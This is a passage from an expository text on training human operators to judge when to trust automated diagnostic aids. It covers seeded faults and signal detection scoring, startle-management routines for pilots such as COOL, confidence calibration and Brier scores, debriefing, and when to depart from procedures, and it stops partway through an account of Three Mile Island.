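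The failure rate of new automation may be unknown, in which case trainees can work through a range of possible rates. If the aid fails once in 100 diagnoses, the threshold for rejecting its diagnosis is about 0.2, and if it fails once in 10,000, the threshold is about 20. A single disagreement from the cross-check, which has a ratio of 9, justifies rejection at the first rate but not the second. If a second, independent check of the same quality also disagrees, the combined ratio is 81, which justifies rejection at both rates. An operator who can safely wait or hold the system steady should use the time for the second check.

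Instructors also need to score false rejections. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that a person who rejects everything would otherwise appear to detect errors perfectly. They recommend a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell wrong cases from right ones from how readily they reject:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong advice rejected) − *z*(share of correct advice rejected)

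Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one trainee rejects 90% of wrong diagnoses but also 50% of correct ones. Her *d′* is 1.28 − 0, or 1.28. Another rejects 70% of wrong diagnoses and 5% of correct ones, so his *d′* is 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17. He catches fewer errors but is better at telling good advice from bad. He may need to lower his threshold for rejecting a diagnosis. The first trainee needs to learn better cues.

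Reviewers can catch more errors without becoming more skilled if they reject more work overall. In Gan and Gan's illustrative simulation of an organisation, reviewers who lose their automated checker detect 21.5% of errors if they wrongly reject 5% of good work, and 50.6% if they wrongly reject 20%. These figures do not describe real reviewers, but they show why people running a training programme that reports only the errors caught may mistake a greater readiness to reject work for an improvement in skill.

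Trainees should finish with a long series of cases in which the aid is nearly always right. Recorded cases take less time than full simulator runs, so an instructor can fit many more into an afternoon. Trainees who keep rejecting correct advice in this series are probably still as quick to doubt the aid as they were in earlier practice, when it failed more often.

### Announced, hidden and seeded faults

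Instructors can announce a fault in the aid, hide it in a simulator session, or plant it in real work.

An announced fault suits beginners. The instructor tells them that the aid's next diagnosis is wrong, and they work out which readings disprove it. This should not distort their idea of how often the aid fails, because they know the fault is staged. But it gives them no practice at becoming suspicious on their own, so they may never think of checking a diagnosis unless someone tells them to, even if they know how to disprove it.

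Hidden faults, which the Berlin experiments used, provide that practice. Their main drawback is the distorted threshold. Trainees may also learn that only simulators contain traps, and so check carefully in training but stop when they return to work. Instructors can reduce both problems by including many sessions in which the aid never fails.

Seeded faults are known errors that an organisation plants among real cases. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then tell the screener afterwards that the weapon was a test. These tests show how people check during ordinary work, when they are busy or bored and no instructor is watching.

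Seeding faults also brings new dangers, because someone may act on a planted error before anyone removes it, or dismiss a real fault as another test. Seeding is therefore suitable only where the organisation can hold back the result, as it can with a report or a software change awaiting approval. It would be reckless to plant a false classification in a Patriot battery during combat, or a false speed reading in an airliner carrying passengers. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted faults and be able to stop each one from taking effect. The operator should learn straight after the decision that the fault was planted.

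With the costs and cross-check used above, seeding a fault in one of every 100 diagnoses would lower the threshold to about 0.2. An operator who adjusted to that rate would still accept a diagnosis that passed the check, because agreement has a ratio of 0.11, which is below the threshold. At one in 50, the threshold would fall to just under 0.1, and the operator would start rejecting diagnoses even when the check supported them. A manager who keeps adding faults to get more test results can therefore change how operators treat real diagnoses.

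When planted faults are rare, individual scores take a long time to collect. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones measures *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. If one case in 100 contained a planted fault, an operator would have to review 10,000 cases to see 100 faults. An organisation can pool results from many people to learn how well a team checks, and use simulator sessions to assess individuals.

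The same cases can show whether people defer to the aid too much. Gan and Gan propose scoring the person alone, the aid alone and the two together. If the person and the aid contribute independent evidence and the person uses all of it, the square of their joint *d′* should equal the sum of the squares of their separate *d′* scores. For example, a person with a score of 1.65 and an aid with a score of 2.5 should reach about 3.0 together. A lower joint score may mean that the person is deferring to the aid, or that both rely on the same evidence. This calculation works only if the aid gives a graded score, because a pass or fail discards information.

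Gan and Gan also stress that seeded cases measure how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. The Berlin results are another reason for caution, because students who had learned to catch missing alarms still followed a wrong diagnosis. An organisation should keep adding to the seeded cases errors the automation has made in real use, including those its operators missed.

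## Handling the first seconds of a surprise

An operator who understands a system well and has practised on varied faults can still do the wrong thing in the first seconds of a real one. The crew of flight 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the stall warning. Researchers and airlines have tried giving pilots a short routine for these first seconds. The trials so far suggest that a routine can improve the decisions pilots make once the aircraft is stable, but can also distract them from flying.

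### How surprise and stress combine

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, proposed a model that starts from the pilot's frame, or current explanation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The frame tells the pilot what to expect. While the readings fit, the pilot needs little effort to interpret them.
2. A reading doesn't fit. If the mismatch is large enough, the pilot is surprised.
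3. The pilot looks for the cause and has to adjust the frame or find another. This reframing takes deliberate thought.
4. If the event is also sudden or threatening, startle brings a rapid rise in stress. Stress occupies working memory and makes it harder to direct attention, so reframing becomes harder just when the pilot needs it.
5. The pilot may then adopt a wrong frame or be left with none, and no longer know which readings matter.

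Stress is also thought to push people from analysis towards intuition. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, a pilot may then apply a frame that only partly fits the situation, because recent experience made it easy to recall. The BEA suspected something similar on flight 447, where the crew may have remembered a response to stall warnings that suits take-off.

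Training could help at several of these points. Landman (2019) returned to the model in a thesis that covers domain expertise, judgement skills, and variable and practical training, as well as fatigue and cockpit design. Knowledge gives pilots more frames to choose from, and varied practice gives them experience of changing frames. A calming routine is meant to reduce the stress in the fourth step.

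### The same stall, with and without warning

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, the Dutch group of Landman, Groen and colleagues also measured how much surprise alone can harm a skill that pilots have just practised. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from eight upsets in a simulator, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced one further stall twice, once with warning and once without, and half faced the surprise version first.

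To surprise the pilots, the researchers told them that the stall exercises were over and a session on sensory illusions had begun. They asked each pilot to rate any sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttles. While the pilot was looking down, a simulated tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds, and the simulator secretly trimmed the nose up.

| Result | With warning | Surprised |
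|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic thrust first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered it promptly and avoided a further stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to respond | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer of the four recovery steps when surprised, and none followed more. All of them recovered safely both times.

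Some of the delay probably came from pilots looking away. Looking away may also explain part of the largest difference in the table. The simulated stall dropped one wing if the pilot was slow to stop it, so a pilot who looked up late also had to deal with a roll. A pilot who made a strong rolling input at about the same time as lowering the nose was not counted as having lowered the nose first. Many pilots missed steps even when they had been warned. Landman and colleagues accept that the surprise might have affected fully proficient pilots less.

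The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unannounced stall and 1.4 for the announced one. But their anxiety ratings did not differ reliably, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both cases. Surprise can apparently disrupt a practised response without adding much stress. *Keep Calm and Reframe*, the researchers' later article for practitioners, warns that even a minor surprise can lead pilots to respond by reflex.

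Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, found a similar result with students, private pilots and commercial pilots. Participants handled unexpected engine failures and stalls worse than expected ones, but those who did badly were not the ones with the highest arousal. Commercial pilots did not do significantly better than novices.

A more recent experiment seems to point the other way. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. Pilots who reported being more startled sorted the numbers more slowly, but surprise had no significant effect.

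These results can both be right, because sorting numbers measures a pilot's spare mental capacity in the half-minute after an event. A pilot can have plenty of it and still hold the wrong explanation. A routine for the first seconds therefore needs to help pilots reframe the situation as well as manage stress.

### Routines short enough to remember

Airlines already teach decision-making aids such as DODAR (diagnosis, options, decision, assigning tasks and review). In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) object that these aids begin with a diagnosis, which a startled or surprised pilot may be unable to make.

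Newer routines put something before it. One is "Breathe, Analyze, Decide". Another, "Unload, Roll, Power", borrows words that pilots know from recovering an upset aircraft, and its developers later turned it into "Reset, Observe, Confirm". Landman and colleagues designed their own version, called COOL, so that they could control exactly what pilots learned:

- *Calm down.* Take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice any force on the controls.
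- *Observe.* Before analysing anything, call out the nose angle, speed, bank, height and rate of climb, and say what the aircraft is doing.
- *Outline.* Say what makes sense and what doesn't, then name the problem. If the cause is unclear, describe the behaviour, for example as trouble controlling pitch.
- *Lead.* State a plan and carry it out. The plan can include trying a control input to learn more.

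### Better decisions, worse flying

Landman and colleagues tested COOL with 24 Dutch airline pilots, who each flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft alone. All heard a ten-minute talk on startle and surprise and flew the same five practice scenarios. Twelve also received a ten-minute briefing on COOL and feedback on how they used it. The researchers intervened in the random assignment four times to keep the groups similar, and the groups did about equally well in a test beforehand.

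Four test flights followed. In one, a wing flap failed to extend and the aircraft rolled. In another, cargo broke loose during take-off and slid towards the tail, which pitched the nose up. In the third, a bird strike set off a false stall warning. In the last, the displayed speed drifted below the true speed. The researchers scored each pilot against a list of sensible actions.

| Share of criteria met | COOL group | Control group |
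|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosis | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The differences in control and decisions are unlikely to be due to chance. Pilots who had learned COOL gave themselves a margin more often. When the speed display was wrong, seven of the 12 lengthened their final approach, compared with four in the control group. After the cargo moved, five of 11 flew a higher circuit than planned, compared with one of 11 in the control group.

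The COOL pilots did worse than the control group earlier in the flights. When the flap failed, all 12 control pilots kept the bank below 40 degrees, but only eight COOL pilots did. When the cargo moved, ten COOL pilots let the nose rise past 20 degrees, and four of them brought it back down within ten seconds of the shift. Eight control pilots let the nose rise that far, and six of them brought it back down in that time.

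The cockpit recordings suggest that starting the "Observe" step too early was one reason. Recordings survived for eight of the ten COOL pilots whose aircraft had pitched up too far, and five of the eight had started observing before recovering. One took a deep breath, then reported that the pitch was still increasing past 30 degrees and that he could hear a stall warning. The researchers had told all of them that flying the aircraft came first, and all had agreed. But the recordings do not explain the flap result, since neither of the two pilots with usable audio there had started observing too soon.

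COOL did not measurably reduce pilots' anxiety. The COOL group rated theirs at 5.0 out of 10 on average and the control group at 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The routine also did not help pilots find the cause, although the researchers had expected it to. The same number of pilots in each group identified each fault, and nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved.

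It is unclear why the decisions improved. Calling out the readings may have drawn pilots' attention to how little margin they had, whatever the cause. About a quarter of the control pilots said almost nothing during the tests. But the trial cannot separate the effects of the four steps. The pilots also knew the researchers were testing whether COOL worked, which may have made them too eager to use it. They took the tests straight after the training, which probably exaggerated both the benefit and the harm.

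### A larger effect from broader training

Gillen (2016) tested whether targeted training for startle can improve pilots' reactions, and reported a benefit with no obvious drawback. The study used 40 two-pilot crews from a US airline who had just finished their regular simulator training. Twenty-one of the crews received about another hour of training, made up of a briefing, a mnemonic to say aloud, and simulator practice. The motto was "live for the next 60 seconds".

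Half the crews then flew an approach to Newark with little fuel and a landing gear leg that would not extend. The other half, cruising at 35,000 feet, briefly lost their speed and altitude readings and the autopilot, as on flight 447, and then got an engine fire warning. On a five-point scale where 3 met the FAA standard, trained crews averaged 3.71 and untrained crews 2.58. The gap was almost the same in both scenarios, and no crew lost control.

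These figures come from a weaker comparison than COOL's, though they look more impressive. Gillen graded the crews himself, and the untrained crews got no extra practice. The extra hour also covered much of what the tests required. The briefing included keeping track of time and fuel, and the nose angles and thrust settings to fly in an unusual event, which are the remedy for lost speed readings. The trained crews may have done better because they had just reviewed the answer. That would still be a good reason to give the training, but it would be little evidence that the mnemonic helped.

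Field and colleagues studied the "Unload, Roll, Power" routine for the European regulator in *Startle Effect Management* (2018). According to Landman and colleagues, pilots rated the routine 8.3 out of 10 on average and called out more observations when they used it. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* recovery method, a later study, counts this as evidence of better decisions. But Landman and colleagues point out that the pilots' task was to carry out the routine properly, not to make the best decision. Pilots also told Field's team informally that they did not use such methods in full on real flights.

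A further weakness of all these trials is that people in simulator studies expect something unexpected to happen, as Sharma and Ganuthula note. A pilot six hours into a quiet night flight is not expecting a surprise and may not remember that there is a routine for handling one.

### A procedure for when there is no procedure

COOL is a procedure that crews can use in situations no other procedure covers, because it sets only the order of their thinking. They look, say what they think is happening, and choose a plan, and they have to work out the content of each step themselves. An engine fire checklist, by contrast, specifies what to do about an engine fire.

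It is still a rule in that the operator has to recognise when it applies. The pilots who began calling out readings before recovering the aircraft applied it too soon.

The routine also depends on what its user already knows. Three of the four faults in the COOL trial were kinds that pilots meet in training. On the fourth, a cargo shift, the COOL group made more of the sensible decisions, meeting 18 of 34 criteria against 10 of 34 for the other group. Each pilot could count up to three times in those totals, so the difference is only suggestive.

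One pilot's recording shows how the routine may have helped. The pilot never found out what was wrong, but noticed that adding thrust pushed the nose up beyond what the controls could hold. So the pilot decided to control pitch with the throttle, and later to try landing without flaps. Although the cause was unfamiliar, the pilot already knew how thrust and flaps affect the nose. Everyone in the trial had felt the effect of the flaps in a familiarisation flight.

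None of these trials shows that a routine helps operators who are unfamiliar with the underlying principle. An operator who has never learned how thrust affects pitch can call out every reading correctly and still not know what to try. A routine is therefore a poor substitute for teaching how the system works, and an airline with only an hour for training might do better to spend most of it on nose angles and thrust settings, as Gillen did.

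### When not to pause

A pause is safe only if the system stays safe throughout. On flight 447, a pilot who sat back and took a breath with the nose still high would have kept climbing towards a stall. The crew first needed a holding action, such as setting the usual nose angle and thrust for cruise.

Other situations call for a different action before any pause. If an aircraft is rolling or pitching out of control, the pilot has to stop the movement first. At a stall warning, the pilot should lower the nose, then level the wings and add thrust as needed. The pilot should do this even if the warning might be false, provided there is height to spare. In the COOL trial, the researchers expected pilots to lower the nose after the bird strike and only then decide whether the alarm was real. If an engine fails on the take-off run, the crew should carry out the decision they have already agreed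 on, and if there is smoke in the cockpit, they should put on oxygen masks. In each case the crew can start observing once the urgent action is done and the aircraft is steady.

Landman and colleagues suggest starting the routine with a step such as "Fly" and having pilots practise recognising when to begin it. Practising only with faults that leave time to think would teach trainees that the routine always comes first, so an instructor could mix in faults that need immediate recovery and note whether trainees start calling out readings before the aircraft is under control.

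The routine could also be shorter. Pilots in the trial thought it was too elaborate for someone who had really been startled, and saw "Calm down" and "Observe" as its core. Some wanted to call out fewer readings, and to say "speed is low" rather than give the number. Others suggested that in a two-pilot crew, only the pilot who isn't flying should observe, leaving the other free to fly. This could not be tested because the trial had only one pilot in each cockpit.

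## Matching confidence to accuracy

COOL and similar routines end with pilots naming a problem and choosing a plan. How far they should commit to the plan depends on how likely the diagnosis is to be right, and feeling confident is poor evidence that it is. Calibration is the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated operator is 80% sure of each of 50 diagnoses, about 40 will be correct.

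### Writing down a forecast

An instructor can help operators practise calibration by pausing a simulator scenario and asking them to write down their diagnosis, the probability that it is right, and the next sign they expect to see. The scenario then continues, and the operators find out whether their diagnosis and prediction were right.

Suppose the level in a chemical tank is falling. The operator writes "outlet valve stuck open, 80%" and predicts that the next tank will start to fill within two minutes. If the first tank is leaking instead, the second will not fill, so the prediction helps distinguish the two explanations. Predicting that the level in the first tank will keep falling would not help, because that would happen in either case. The operator also gets feedback long before anyone confirms the cause.

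In a crew, everyone should write before anyone speaks, so that one person's certainty doesn't influence the others. If the aim is to calibrate intuition, the instructor should allow only a few seconds, because an operator who has a minute will record a deliberate analysis instead. Pauses remove time pressure, so some scenarios still need to run without them.

### Scoring confidence

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average of (*f* − *d*)² over all the diagnoses, where *f* is the stated probability and *d* is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

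Take an operator who claims 90% confidence in 20 diagnoses and is right in 14:

- 14 right: 14 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.14
- 6 wrong: 6 × (0.9 − 0)² = 4.86
- Brier score: (0.14 + 4.86) / 20 = 0.25

He could have got the same score by saying 50% every time. If he had said 70%, his score would have been (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 20 = 0.21.

The gap of 0.04 equals his squared calibration error, (0.9 − 0.7)². This is no coincidence. When someone always states the probability *f* and is right in a share *p* of cases, the score is *p*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to:

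(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. Operators therefore can't expect to improve their scores by reporting more or less confidence than they have.

With only 20 cases, the standard error of the operator's success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, and the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%. The instructor can be fairly sure that the operator is overconfident, because someone who is right 90% of the time would get 14 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 90 attempts. But the instructor can't tell whether the operator should have been saying 60% or 80%.

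Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. Several pauses in one scenario do not count as separate cases, since an operator who settles on a wrong diagnosis at the first pause will often still hold it at the second. Adding short recorded cases can bring the total up to the number needed.

### Knowing which diagnoses to doubt

A person can be perfectly calibrated and still make useless predictions. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, give the example of a doctor who says before every birth that the chance of a boy is 50%. The doctor is well calibrated, because about half of the babies are boys, but parents learn nothing. The doctor lacks discrimination, the ability to tell cases where something will happen from cases where it won't.

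The Brier score combines both qualities. It equals calibration error minus discrimination plus the variability of the outcomes. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of diagnoses that were right at that probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those shares and *p*, the overall share of diagnoses that were right. Variability is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for all four operators in this invented example because each was right in 14 of 20 cases.

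| Confidence the operator states | Diagnoses that were right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 14 of 20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 14 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten, 50% for ten | 9 of 10, 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 100% for ten, 80% for ten | 9 of 10, 5 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The operator who says 100% or 80% gets a slightly worse Brier score than the one who always says 70%, but she would be the more useful colleague because her "80%" marks the diagnoses that someone should check. An instructor who reported only the Brier score would miss that she mainly needs to lower her numbers, while the other operator needs to learn which of his diagnoses are weak.

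The score also depends on how hard the faults are. Stone and Opel describe a pattern in which people are overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time and underconfident on questions they get right 80–100% of the time. A session full of difficult faults will therefore make most operators look overconfident, so comparing scores from before and after training requires faults of similar difficulty.

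### Who learns to be well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the classic example of people whose confidence matches their accuracy. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler, in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 90%. Forecasters practise every day, find out within 24 hours whether they were right, and use a consistent definition of rain. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are also close to perfectly calibrated, and they get prompt feedback too.

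These examples cannot prove that the feedback was responsible. Forecasters also have good cues, historical records and computer models, none of which a crew has for a novel failure.

Doctors learn in less helpful conditions. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency physicians see the immediate result of a treatment but not all of its long-term consequences, and that the patients who come back are not typical of those they treated. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists clinicians' diagnoses among the expert judgements that researchers have found to be overconfident.

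### What calibration training changes

Experiments give more direct evidence that people can learn calibration. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes the best-known one, in which people judged 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, the experimenters showed them how often they had been right at each level of confidence and discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, showed the same pattern.

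Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought people improved this suddenly because they had learned to make a simple adjustment to the numbers they stated. People already have some sense of which answers are right, since their accuracy rises with their confidence, but they may be bad at turning that feeling into a number. Someone who discovers that they are right only 70% of the time when they say "90%" can start saying "70%" without getting better at spotting errors.

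The adjustment also depends on the kind of feedback. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions. Telling them who had won had very little effect. Showing them how their stated probabilities compared with the results improved their calibration, again in a single step. Feedback about their discrimination did not improve it; such feedback can show people that they fail to tell strong teams from weak ones, but not how to recognize a strong team.

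Stone and Opel tested two kinds of training with questions about art history. Feedback on people's confidence made them less overconfident but no better at discriminating. Teaching them about art improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident. Overconfidence may also explain why people in the spacecraft experiments who had learned how the system worked took on more manual control than they could manage. An airline that adds system knowledge to its training should therefore also check whether trainees become overconfident.

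Training has had mixed results with professionals. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger, rating their confidence in each answer. They also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the populations of 20 cities.

The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better afterwards. But on the true-or-false questions, the analysts started out underconfident, and the course made them more so. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made analysts less confident in general but no better at monitoring their own judgement. The study had no untrained comparison group, but answering similar questions twice seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

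An underconfident operator can also do harm, by shutting down a healthy plant or ignoring a correct warning, so instructors should avoid general advice to be less sure. They can instead group an operator's diagnoses by stated confidence and show the operator how many in each group were right, separately for each kind of judgement. One such review early in a programme may provide most of the benefit of calibration feedback. After that, it is probably more useful to teach operators better cues, with occasional scoring to catch new overconfidence.

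None of these experiments involved operators diagnosing failing machinery. Because calibration carries over poorly between tasks, a quiz about cities is unlikely to help pilots much in flight, and airlines should have them practise calibration on aircraft faults instead.

### Reconstructing a decision

Operators can see from a score that their confidence was misplaced, but they need to talk through individual cases to find out why. They usually do this in a debrief, a discussion held to learn from a recent event. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of research for child-welfare agencies, lists the common questions: what did people expect to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what could they do better?

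For operators, the instructor can ask these questions at each decision, starting from the written forecasts. At the first pause, what had the operator seen, what did she think it meant, and what did she expect next? When the second tank failed to fill, did she notice, and did her confidence fall? An operator who wrote 80% at the first pause and 80% again after her prediction failed has probably explained the evidence away, which an instructor who looked only at her final diagnosis would miss.

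Simulator recordings help settle what was on the screen at the time. According to QIC-WD's summary of a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by Keiser and Arthur, debriefs work particularly well when people can consult objective records of the event. Team debriefs about teamwork worked better when the team led them, and individual debriefs worked better when an expert led them.

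The overall evidence for debriefing is encouraging. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs of about 18 minutes improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations over comparison conditions. Without three unusually large results, the benefit was 0.54. Muñoz (2022) reports that Keiser and Arthur's 2021 analysis found a benefit of 0.79. That analysis covered 61 studies, according to the Australian Catholic University.

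Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as a 25% improvement in performance. That figure matches a change in rank, not a 25% reduction in errors. A benefit of 0.67 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 75th.

Many of the studies also did not assign people at random. The benefit was 1.07 standard deviations on subjective ratings of performance but 0.58 on objective measures. Debriefs with a facilitator appeared to be three times as effective as those without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Video made little difference. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli looked only at performance, so their analysis cannot show whether debriefing improves calibration.

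### Luck and hindsight

Debriefing can also teach the wrong lesson if people confuse a good decision with a good result. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, advises teams to reinforce what went well and avoid blaming individuals, which is sensible as long as they avoid that confusion.

Suppose a pressure reading climbs, and the operator reasonably puts the chance of a faulty sensor at 80% and of a real blockage at 20%. The loss is 1 unit for an unnecessary shutdown and 50 for ignoring a real blockage. Waiting therefore loses 0.2 × 50 = 10 units on average, while shutting down loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Waiting is the worse choice, yet it will turn out well four times out of five. If the instructor praises the operator each time it does, the operator will learn to wait. A colleague who shuts the plant down will usually find that the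 shutdown was unnecessary, and may learn to stop doing it.

The instructor can avoid this by discussing the decision before revealing the cause. In a simulator, the instructor can also rerun the scenario with a real blockage, so the operator sees what the same decision would have led to.

Hindsight bias affects instructors even more than trainees, because instructors know the fault before the session begins. Once someone knows that a probe has blocked, the one reading that revealed it looks obvious and the six that pointed elsewhere look like noise. Kelly and Mandel cite research suggesting that just learning the right answer can contribute to this bias and make people overconfident.

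One safeguard is to have another instructor, who doesn't know the fault, work through each new scenario and write down a diagnosis and a probability at every pause. If that instructor assigned the correct diagnosis a probability of only 40% at the second pause, nobody should fault a trainee for being unsure there. The BEA's comparison of flight 447 with seventeen similar events was a safeguard of the same kind.

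### Seeing a scenario as experts do

Trainees can also compare themselves with experienced operators who have worked through a scenario in this way. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, turned this comparison into a training method, which Gary Klein and others later developed under the name ShadowBox.

The trainee reads or watches a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options and writes down the reasons. The options may be actions, goals to put first, cues to watch or information to look for. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and notes what the experts noticed that he or she missed. If the experts disagreed, the trainee also sees the minority view. The experts rank the options and give their reasons only once, and do not have to attend the training.

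*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes three trials. In Hintze's trial, 29 recently promoted fire officers worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who had seen the experts' answers matched the experts more closely, averaging 86.9, than the 15 who had not, who averaged 73.6. Hintze did not adjust for how well the officers had done at the start.

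Klein and Borders then tried the method on about 60 US Marines, using scenarios that involved civilians, such as taking control of a village that might contain a hostile militia. The exercise took about three hours and included no discussion. Marines who saw the experts' answers chose the experts' first option 46% of the time in their first scenario and 59% in their fourth. Those who did not see them ended at 44%. Individual results varied widely, and eight of the 29 Marines who saw the answers agreed with the experts less at the end than at the beginning.

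In the third trial, 30 soldiers used tablets for an average of 47 minutes, and agreement rose from 48% to 58%. This trial had no comparison group, and all the soldiers took the scenarios in the same order, so the last scenario may have been easier.

Klein and Borders both worked for the company behind ShadowBox, but the larger problem is that none of their three trials tested whether trainees did better in a real or simulated emergency. All three measured how well trainees agreed with experts, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how agreement translates into performance on the job. They had also used the method with control-room operators in petrochemical plants, but gave no results for them.

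### When the experts are wrong

The choice of experts in the military trials shows why agreement with experts is a weak standard. Klein and Borders began with eight people and dropped five whose answers did not fit the trust-building approach to civilians that the training was meant to teach. There was a reason to exclude these five, since they had extensive combat experience overseas but little experience working cooperatively with civilians. Even so, the trainees' scores measured how far they had come to agree with three people the researchers had kept partly for their views.

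Experts can also agree for years and be wrong. Larrick and Feiler give the example of doctors who accepted bloodletting for centuries. More recently, much of the financial industry adopted the same formula for estimating how the risks of different investments were linked, and it ignored how mortgage failures could spread. A panel of experienced 737 pilots in early 2018 would probably have agreed that pulling back on the control column interrupts an unwanted nose-down movement, which was true of every 737 except the MAX.

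Training planners can test a panel of experts the way they test trainees. The experts should state probabilities before they know what failed, and the planner can score those against the fault in the simulator. Where an answer depends on how the equipment works, an engineer who knows the latest version should check it. Some of the experts should have trained at different airlines or plants, since people who learned from the same instructors may share the same mistake. If the panel still agrees but the simulator or the engineer shows it is wrong, the planner has found a false belief that probably extends well beyond the panel, and should write a scenario around it.

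## Teaching when to follow a procedure and when to leave it

Experts also write procedures, so a mistake that a whole panel shares can end up in a checklist. Operators should still follow procedures most of the time, and the hard part is teaching them to recognise when they shouldn't.

### Why operators should usually follow procedures

In 1842 a train crashed and caught fire at Meudon, near Paris, killing 55 passengers. Many could not get out because railway staff had locked the carriage doors, and the rule on locking doors changed afterwards. *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, by Le Coze and Journé, includes the crash among several disasters that led to safer rules. Such rules let people benefit from accidents they have never heard of, whereas a crew that improvises can use only what it remembers or works out on the spot.

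Procedures also help people work together. Two pilots who have never met can predict each other's next steps if they learned the same procedure. NASA's *Pilot Response to Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a set of comments from a symposium, mentions crews who have learned different words for abandoning a take-off ("reject", "abort" or "stop"). One participant warned against relying on common sense because it differs from person to person.

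A written list also helps most under stress, when operators are least able to recall the steps.

Accident statistics alone are weak evidence that departing from procedures is dangerous. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that listed departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. But that count does not show a danger if crews depart from procedures just as often on flights that end safely.

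### Two opposite errors

A plant with 50 components that can each fail in one way has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 possible sets of three, even ignoring the order in which they fail. Many of these need the same response, so the plant doesn't need a separate procedure for each, but nobody can check in advance that its procedures suit every combination.

Dekker's main point is that operators can go wrong in two ways. They can keep to a procedure that no longer fits, or they can depart from one that would have worked. His example of the first is the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, in which, he writes, the firefighters who died were those who obeyed the rule to carry their tools everywhere. (This example has the same weakness as the accident statistics, since he chose it knowing how it ended.)

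Managers who respond to an accident by demanding stricter compliance will reduce bad departures from procedure but increase cases of the first error, because people will wait for stronger evidence before they adapt. Managers who simply allow more freedom will get the reverse. In the terms used earlier for advice from automation, both policies change how readily people depart from procedure without making them better at judging when they should. Dekker wants organisations to train that skill, but admits that how to do so "remains elusive".

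### From named accidents to symptoms

The nuclear industry has gone further than most in designing procedures for crews who don't know what has failed, largely because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, stuck open and let water escape. A light on the panel suggested it had closed. The operators had learned to expect a leak to lower both the pressure and the water level in the pressuriser, but the pressure fell while the level rose. They had also learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water that was keeping the reactor core covered, and about half of the core melted.

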